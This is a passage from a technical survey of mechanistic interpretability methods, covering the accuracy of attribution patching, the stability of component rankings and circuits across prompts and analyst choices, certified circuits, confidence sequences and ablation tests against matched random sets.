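$$LD(a_{\text{clean}}) - LD(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})^\top \nabla_a LD(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

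The left side is the denoising effect before normalisation. The right side multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. One backward pass, the calculation used to adjust weights in training, gives the gradients for all components at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore replace the whole sweep. Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster for every head of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 token positions.

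A gradient taken in the clean run estimates the noising effect instead, so a researcher checking an estimate has to patch in the same direction.

### Where a straight line goes wrong

Suppose a head's attention weight on "Mary" is

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where *s* is the head's raw attention score for that word, and the logit difference is 4σ(*s*). The curve is steep around *s* = 0 and almost flat by *s* = 6. If *s* is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, noising the score lowers the attention weight from 0.998 to 0.5 and the logit difference by 1.99. But the slope at *s* = 6 is only 0.0099, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 6 × 0.0099 = 0.06. For denoising, the slope at *s* = 0 is 1, and the estimate is 6, three times the true effect. The same component would rank far too low in one direction and far too high in the other.

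Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention of this kind causes many false negatives, which are components with large effects but small estimates. Cancellation causes others. For example, a component might raise the logit difference by 1 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

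### Following the curve

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. It scores the connection from component *u* to component *v* as

$$(a'_u - a_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

where *a* and *a′* are the clean and corrupted outputs of *u*, *e* and *e′* are the two prompts' token embeddings, and *L* is the loss, such as the negative logit difference. The gradient is with respect to the input of *v*. Hanna and colleagues used five steps. On many of their six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than circuits from a single gradient, though exact patching sometimes beat both.

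Blending the prompts changes all the components at once. As Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the scores therefore include interactions between components and don't estimate the effect of patching one alone. Blending one head's activations at a time avoids this, but with ten steps it takes ten forward and backward passes per head, while an exact patch takes one forward pass.

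AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' method, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. To reduce cancellation between effects, it also blocks the gradient at one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Because AtP\* discards the sign, it can't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones.

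Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\text{effect} \approx \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here δ is the change in activation, *g* is the gradient, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. For large changes, the patch is split into several steps and the formula is applied at each. The table shows each method's results on the attention example, with integrated gradients applied to the score *s* alone.

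| Method | Estimated size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1.99 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the clean run | 0.06 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the corrupted run | 6.00 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 1.39 |
| AtP\* | 1.99 |
| Second-order correction from the clean run, one step | 0.24 |
| Second-order correction from the clean run, five steps | 1.95 |

AtP\* is exact here only because the logit difference is proportional to the attention weight. In a real model, the later layers add curvature, and Zhang and Wang conclude that this added curvature is the main source of error. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2–66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

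That conclusion fits attention heads better than neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched before their activation function and 4.3% for those patched after it. Patching a neuron before or after this function has the same true effect, so the function probably causes most of the difference in error. Researchers can avoid much of this error by taking the gradient after the function, as Kramár and colleagues do.

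Zhang and Wang describe extracting every head's correction from one calculation in which all the heads change together, so each correction also includes interactions with the other heads. Isolating a head's own term would require a separate calculation for each head, which would take more compute than patching that head.

### How closely do the rankings agree?

Zhang and Wang compared rankings of all heads using Kendall's τ, which is the share of head pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

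| Task | Model | τ between estimated and exact effects | τ after one-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | Not reported |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 0.719 | 0.734 |

A τ of 0.568 means about 22% of pairs are in the wrong order. Yet on the same task, attribution patching found eight of the top ten heads and 25 of the top 26. The correction raised these counts to nine and 26 but barely changed τ.

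Head 4.11 is one such miss. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The paper describes 4.11 as a duplicate token head, though Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous token head.

The correction can also increase the error. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, the average error on the five most important heads, as a share of the range of true effects, was 22% without it, 47% with one step and 18% with five. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, five steps reduced the error only from 52% to 41%. Integrated gradients along each head's own path, which should approach the exact effect, also left an error of 41%, so the error there may not come entirely from curvature that a few more steps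 could capture.

Pinier and colleagues checked attribution patching in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, before using it for the function-vector scores in their other models. They compared it with exact patching on the same trials for all 5,120 heads. The Pearson correlation between the effect sizes was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks, was 0.60. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

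Five invented heads are enough to produce this combination.

| Head | True effect | Estimate | True rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.03 | 5 | 3 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because heads A and B dominate it, while the Spearman correlation is 0.60 because every rank counts equally. The errors on A and B are much larger than those on C and E, but only the smaller errors change the order. As in the comparison of noising and denoising, a low rank correlation may come mostly from heads with effects near zero. Rank correlation can also hide a serious error like the one on 4.11, so it matters which heads moved. Overlap doesn't measure order, so two methods can share 19 of their top 20 heads and still rank them differently.

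Agreement can also fail almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared gradient estimates with exact patching on the attention outputs of whole layers in two robot-control models. The Spearman correlation was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5, and the Pearson correlations were similar (0.946 and 0.089). When the corrupted instruction reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right", the estimates at several layers of π0.5 were near zero or slightly positive, while exact patching gave clearly negative effects. Leaving out these instructions raised π0.5's Spearman correlation only to 0.251.

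Nanda had warned that the approximation works better for small activations, such as a head's output, than for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found median errors of 4.1% for heads and 45.4% for the residual stream. But in GR00T N1.7 the estimates worked well for whole layers, so component size alone doesn't determine whether they are reliable. The robot study used the estimates to choose which layers to patch exactly, so they may have missed important layers despite the high correlation.

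### What to patch exactly

Nanda recommends using the estimates to choose the top components and then patching those exactly. This removes false positives but misses false negatives, because components with low estimates are never patched. A claim about the top ten therefore needs exact patches well beyond tenth place in the estimated ranking, where head 4.11 was 27th.

To find suspicious estimates further down the ranking, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order correction by the size of the original estimate, with a suggested cut-off of 0.3. The ratio for component 4.11 was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, this cut-off flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

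Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components with both large and small estimates, added the sample's median error to every remaining estimate, and used their remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. But adding the same number to every estimate leaves their signed order unchanged, so a lower average error doesn't mean a better ranking of the unpatched components.

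Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily remove the errors, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues used separate prompts to learn a correction for each head's average effect. The correction reduced the error by 75–79% on factual recall in two models, but increased it by 52% on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found no clear improvement in identifying the top ten heads.

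Kramár and colleagues put an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect a search could have missed. They patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the groups that include a given component with those that don't. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is less reliable where backup components mask each other's effects.

Researchers can often patch every attention head without relying on gradients, since even the longer sweep for conditional co-ablation took only minutes in an eight-billion-parameter model. Gradients are more useful for neurons and connections, which are too numerous to patch one by one. In those cases, researchers can report an exact order for the components they patched but should treat the order of the rest as provisional.

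## Would other prompts or another analyst give the same ranking?

With a new set of prompts, the components with the largest effects tend to stay near the top of the ranking, but components with similar effects can change places. This can happen even with exact patching, because a component's effect differs from one prompt pair to the next, and the average used for ranking only estimates the average over all prompts of that kind. Another analyst's choice of settings can change the ranking much more than new prompts do.

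### How chance changes the order

Suppose that head A's effect averages 0.30 over all possible IOI prompts and head B's averages 0.25. Both effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 from prompt to prompt, and they vary independently. If a researcher measures both heads on *n* prompts, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{n} + \frac{0.5^2}{n}} \approx \frac{0.71}{\sqrt{n}}$$

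With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.071, larger than the true difference of 0.05, and head B ranks ahead in about 24% of samples. With 1,600 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.018, and head B ranks ahead in only about 0.2% of samples.

A standard deviation larger than the average effect is realistic, since most heads in the IOI circuit vary that much when denoised. Independence is less realistic, because a researcher normally patches both heads on the same prompts. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.8, so that both tend to be large on the same prompts, the chance of a reversal with 100 prompts falls from 24% to 6%. If the correlation is −0.5, the chance rises to 28%. Separate error bars for A and B don't capture this correlation, so the researcher has to subtract one effect from the other on each prompt and see how much the difference varies.

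### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty from a single dataset. From 100 prompt pairs, a researcher draws 100 at random with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and about 37 don't appear at all. The researcher then averages each head's effects over the drawn pairs, ranks the heads again, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. With exact patching, this needs no further model runs because the effects for each pair are already recorded. Each draw should keep all the heads' effects on a pair together to preserve the correlations between them.

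The range of ranks that a head takes across the resamples is too narrow when heads are nearly tied. Suppose ten heads have the same true effect. Chance decides which one comes first in the original data, and that head tends to come first again in the resamples because they reuse the same prompts. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) describes this overconfidence in rankings of academic journals. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap intervals for ranks altogether, because ranked institutions often differ very little. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) discusses a partial remedy, drawing fewer items in each resample than the dataset contains, which makes near-ties easier to see.

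A safer method is to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of heads, making the intervals wide enough that all of them are correct at once with 95% confidence. A head's best possible rank is then one more than the number of heads clearly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of heads minus the number clearly below it. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), which applies the idea to political parties, shows that these rank intervals stay valid in large samples however many ties there are.

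The table adds two heads to the example, with 100 prompts and the same standard deviation. After a simple correction for six comparisons, two heads must differ by at least 0.19 to count as clearly different.

| Head | Measured effect | Rank | Ranks consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.30 | 2 | 2–3 |
| B | 0.25 | 3 | 2–4 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 3–4 |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs. With the same simple correction, a researcher would need about 4,200 prompts before a measured difference of 0.05 was clear. Ranking every head exactly is therefore rarely worthwhile, but a claim such as "head C is first" may need far fewer prompts.

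### What the summary numbers miss

To compare two complete rankings, researchers usually report a single number. Spearman's correlation uses *d*, the difference between a component's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's τ counts pairs of components in the same order and in opposite orders, as in the comparison of gradient estimates with exact patching. The Jaccard index compares only the components above a cut-off. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of top components, it is

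$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two top-ten lists that share eight heads contain 12 different heads in total, so their Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67. The table shows how three changes to a ranking of 144 heads affect each number.

| Change | Spearman | Kendall | Jaccard, top ten | Jaccard, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first head falls to tenth place | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.67 |
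| The tenth and eleventh heads swap places | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1 |
| The top ten stay the same and the other 134 are in random order | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |

Both correlations are almost perfect in the first row, even though a different head now ranks first. In the last row they are close to zero, even though nothing has changed among the heads that a researcher would study. The Jaccard index does not change with reordering inside the top ten, but it drops when two nearly tied heads swap places at the cut-off. None of these measures reflects how large the effects are.

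The Jaccard index also depends on how much of the model a researcher keeps. If two random selections each contain a share *f* of the components, their expected index is about *f*/(2 − *f*). *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports indices of 0.80–0.92 across three samples of prompts, on two tasks in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. But each selection contained the top 70% of heads and MLP layers, and random selections of that size would score about 0.54. Two random selections of ten heads from 144 would have an expected index of about 0.04.

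### How stable are circuits when the prompts change?

Most stability studies rank the connections between components and keep the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt pair at a time, on the IOI and later-year tasks. Across pairs, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

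This spread between prompts doesn't by itself make a ranking unreliable, because averaging reduces its effect. If a connection's standard deviation is half its mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is only 5% of the mean. But many connections may score close to the cut-off, where a small change in score adds or removes them.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each task and model, ran the gradient method EAP-IG on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs to see how much they changed. The Jaccard index averaged 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. It averaged 0.790 when they generated new datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

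| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
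| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |

For the five combinations with all three results, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording. But the gap between the first two columns is odd, because a new dataset also contains sampling noise and, with the same number of prompts, should change the circuit about as much as a bootstrap resample does. The two tests may have differed in another way, such as the amount of data.

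The IOI circuits behind the low Llama figures also worked badly. With the bootstrap, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66–69% of prompts, compared with 15–22% for the circuits from new datasets. Some of them may have been very small. When Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations of the gradient method on the instruction-tuned model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 connections. Two circuits with seven connections each have an index of 0.56 if they share five, so a couple of borderline connections can change the index a lot.

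Circuits were more stable in GPT-2 small than in the larger Llama models, while instruction tuning made little difference. The study compares only two sizes, from different model families, so it can't show that size is the cause.

The circuit also depended on the settings. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5. The circuit changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one of the seven configurations produced a circuit with an index of only 0.086 against the most typical circuit. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

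The connections that recur across circuits can be more informative than the average overlap. On the later-year task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The connection from the layer 10 MLP to the output appeared in 91.5%, and the one from head 9.9 to the output in 83.9%. Reporting these frequencies would show which parts of a circuit depend on the settings.

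Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples to be called stable. Only one of the eight combinations in the table meets this minimum.

### Do different templates use different circuits?

Averaging over more prompts helps only if the prompts share a mechanism. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written from several sentence templates, and identified a circuit for each one separately. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to their templates, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between groups. Circuits also varied with the template in the IOI and later-year tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

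An average over templates can then describe none of them. Suppose half of the prompts use one template and half use another.

| Head | Effect with template 1 | Effect with template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Head Z ranks first on average but second within each template. A bootstrap over the mixed prompts wouldn't reveal this, and with enough prompts it would show a stable lead for Z. Ranking the heads separately for each template would reveal it.

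The finding seems to conflict with the high overlap Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. But they averaged scores over a dataset before selecting each circuit, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits for single prompts, so differences between templates could not average out.

Since a task can have countless templates, Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. They also looked at models trained to have few nonzero weights, which might have forced the templates to share a circuit. The templates' circuits overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same components for different tasks.

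For variation within a template, they propose a new scoring method, CEAP. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the two prompts. CEAP instead weights each gradient by how much the activation changed at that step:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

Here *M* is the output metric, *a* is the activation, and *x⁰* to *xᴷ* are the steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Suppose the output is the sum of two branches' contributions, and *t* goes from 0 to 1 between the prompts. The first branch's activation rises as *t*, and the branch contributes the square of that activation. The second branch's activation rises as *t*², slowly at first, and the branch contributes 1.2 times the square of its activation.

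| Branch | Exact patching effect | EAP-IG, many steps | CEAP, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

EAP-IG puts the branches in the wrong order because it gives too much weight to the early steps, where the second activation has hardly changed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that CEAP always orders such separate branches correctly. They also tested CEAP on four samples of 1,000 prompts each, for three tasks in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, because real networks are not sums of separate branches. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

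### Can different circuits do the same thing?

Two analyses can find the same mechanism even when their results overlap little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. In each of five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits per condition using ACDC, a method that repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest patching effects.

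Of the 75 circuits, those for rare tokens were larger, and each band had connections that the others lacked. These differences made the circuits look specialised, but the connections unique to one band improved performance on the other bands too. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even circuits extracted from the same band differed from one run to the next. If several connections can do the same job, tiny differences in score may decide which one ACDC keeps.

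The tests could detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. Their main experiment could reliably detect only advantages of about 1.3–2.6 percentage points or more, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also varied the tokens but not the sentence template, so it doesn't contradict the results of Wu, Tonin and Cevher. A researcher can tell the two situations apart by testing each circuit on the other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest getting a more stable circuit by repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

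### What if another analyst chooses the settings?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how far reasonable analysts could disagree about IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, using only options that published software offered, and registered the plan before running the main experiment. The choices were the scoring method, the replacement value, the corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, so the results describe the remaining 7,561.

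The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, meaning that they shared 4% of their combined connections. Only 1% of pairs had an index above 0.8. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of its main layers and size class, of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that a large circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that a small circuit in the late layers did. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

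The table shows how often the statements would differ if all analysts agreed on one choice.

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Replacement value | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 27.5% |

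Agreeing on the sample of prompts made almost no difference. Of the seven choices, agreeing on the evaluation metric helped most. Agreeing on circuit size, which results from those choices, helped far more than that. The replacement value and the corrupted prompt together accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, so the choice of baseline matters more than its own rows suggest.

Differences in circuit size also explain much of why the overlap was only 4%. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 has a Jaccard index of only 0.001 with it. Based on Mahale's counts for each size, about 47% of all pairs differed so much in size that their index could not have exceeded 0.04. The median is therefore weak evidence about whether analysts who look for circuits of the same size would find the same connections.

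The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Before Mahale adjusted for size, random circuits appeared more consistent than discovered ones, giving different statements in 67.7% of pairs. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model, so it always produces the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the discovered circuits gave different statements in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. The discovered circuits' advantage came from sizes up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits were more consistent.

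Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as those of Bayat Makou and colleagues were. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, which is barely more than chance given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits do different things. For the smallest circuits, the low agreement may just mean that they didn't work, since their accuracy was about 51%. The largest reached 95% accuracy, but their few errors still fell mostly on different examples.

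The study covers one model, one task and one software library, and a planned repeat on Pythia-160M had not yet been run. Its circuits also come from gradient-based scores for connections, so its figures don't measure how often analysts would disagree about the top heads after exact patching. A November 2026 survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, still lists sensitivity to data and implementation choices as an open challenge.

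### What can a researcher guarantee?

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against small changes to the dataset. The method deletes each example with probability *p*, runs any circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if more than a share τ of the runs select it, excludes it if more than τ reject it, and otherwise abstains, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

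The guarantee works because changing an example can affect only the runs that kept it. If someone adds, removes or replaces *r* examples, a run is unaffected when all of them have been deleted, which has probability *pʳ*. A component's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − *pʳ*, and it stays above one half for any number of changes up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

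With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one change can affect at most 40% of the runs, so a component selected in more than 95% of them is still selected in more than 55% after the change. Two changes could affect 64%, so the guarantee covers only one. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run extends the guarantee to 59 changes but leaves the circuit-finding method very little data.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by such edits, but the bound guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same. If a researcher repeated the whole procedure on the edited dataset, a component's selection rate could fall between one half and τ, and the method would then abstain.

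In GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 58% fewer connections on the IOI task and 75% fewer on the later-year task, although Anani and colleagues chose the best *p* and τ for each task. With intermediate results stored, the 1,000 runs took about 2.4 times as long as one. The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to one dataset, but not an entirely new dataset, another baseline or another metric, and those choices caused most of the disagreement in Mahale's study.

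Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with a different problem, which is that researchers often look at results while an experiment is running. A researcher might check a head's average effect after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts and stop once it looks large enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance, because each extra look is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals *Cₙ* that all contain the true average θ with high probability:

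$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With δ = 0.05, the researcher can check after every prompt and stop at any time, and the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is still at most 5%.

The protection can be expensive. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives an interval of ±0.03 after 2,000 prompts if the researcher fixed that number in advance, and ±0.07 if not. A second construction narrows the interval when scores vary little. It imagines a gambler who bets against each candidate average *m* and has, after *n* prompts,

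$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\right)$$

where *Yₜ* is the score on prompt *t* and λₜ is a bet chosen before seeing it. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The interval excludes every *m* against which it has done so. On IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, this gave about ±0.005 after 2,000 prompts. For a set of 13 heads, 102 prompts were enough to establish that patching them restored at least 90% of the logit difference on average, compared with 1,875 for the simple bound.

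When a researcher scans 144 heads and reports the best, its score is more likely to be high by chance than if only one head had been tested, so Asiaee recommends dividing the 5% error rate among the heads or using another correction for multiple comparisons. To show that one head ranks above another, the researcher tracks the difference between them on the same prompts. The method also requires scores within a fixed range, and Asiaee's version sets negative effects to 0 and effects above 1 to 1. This could distort a ranking. A head with an effect of 0.2 on half of the prompts and −0.2 on the rest would average 0.1 instead of 0, and a consistently harmful head such as 10.7 would score 0, the same as a head with no effect.

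Asiaee notes that such intervals apply to one metric and one set of interventions, and don't show that the metric captures the mechanism.

### A stable ranking can be wrong

More prompts reduce random error, but not an error that recurs on every prompt. If a backup always makes up for part of a head's effect, a larger sample only makes the head's low rank more certain. Name mover 9.6, for example, would probably stay near the bottom of the noising ranking however many prompts a researcher added. Analysts who all use the same baseline can also agree on such a ranking, because their results share the same error.

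Patching the whole residual stream at one layer always has an effect of exactly 1, so the result has no sampling error and every analyst would get the same one. But it doesn't help locate the components that matter.

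## How do researchers test whether the top-ranked components form the mechanism?

In separate tests, researchers remove the top-ranked components as a group, run the model with only that group intact, and check predictions about what each component passes on. These tests can rule out a proposed mechanism, but they rarely identify a single mechanism, because circuits that share few connections can pass the same tests.

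| Test | What the researcher does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Removes the top *k* components | Comparable random sets do as much damage |
| Faithfulness | Keeps the top *k* and replaces everything else | The output moves far from the full model's, in either direction |
| Path patching | Changes the signal along one connection | A connection that the proposal relies on makes no difference |
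| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | The output changes |
| Known mechanism | Applies the method to a model built to work in a specified way | The method prefers other components to the built-in ones |
| Specificity | Removes one task's components and tests other tasks | Unrelated tasks suffer as much |
| Randomised network | Repeats the whole analysis on networks with random weights | The random networks score as well |

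### Removal against matched random sets

Removing any 20 heads from a model does some damage, so a researcher compares the top-ranked set with *R* random sets of the same size and counts how many, *b*, do at least as much damage when removed. The p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*R* + 1), the probability of a result at least this good if the ranking were no better than chance. With 20 random sets, it can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Pinier and colleagues used five random orderings of the heads, so the lowest possible p-value for any one model was 0.17, although similar results across 17 models make up for much of this limitation.

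Researchers also learn little about how much random sets vary if they draw only a few. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They scored heads by where they attend, using 12 versions of the score to select 12 sets of 100 heads. They then forced each set to attend to one picture in a grid of four, and measured how much more probable the right answer became when they chose the right picture instead of a wrong one. The effect for single random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could have made almost any result look good or bad. None of the 12 selected sets clearly beat its random sets.

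A second test blocked the heads' attention to the image and gave a different result. For two of the 12 sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, while for 250 random sets it had almost no effect. The number of random sets mattered because Kadir and Sonntag had to correct for testing 12 sets. The corrected p-value was 0.048 with 250 random sets, but it could not have been lower than 0.57 with 20.

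The random sets should also match the top-ranked set in layer and type of component, since removing a whole MLP layer usually does more damage than removing a head. The researcher should choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, because the top heads on any one set rank high partly by luck. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) did this for a copying task in GPT-2 small. On new prompts, removing the top five heads did more damage than removing any of 1,000 random sets or 1,000 layer-matched sets (p = 0.001 for each).

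Huang also shows that researchers can get the removal itself wrong. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs in a final projection, so zeroing part of the projection's output doesn't remove one particular head. Scores from zeroing after the projection had a correlation of only 0.057 with scores from zeroing before it, and the two methods' top five heads didn't overlap.

Even a well-matched random set leaves another explanation open. Some places in a network may be so sensitive that any disturbance of a certain size does damage, whatever the component there was computing. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers. Replacing a block's output *x* with its average adds a disturbance

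$$\Delta = \bar{x} - x$$

to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same numbers in a shuffled order, which keeps the size and location of the disturbance but breaks its link to what the block computed.

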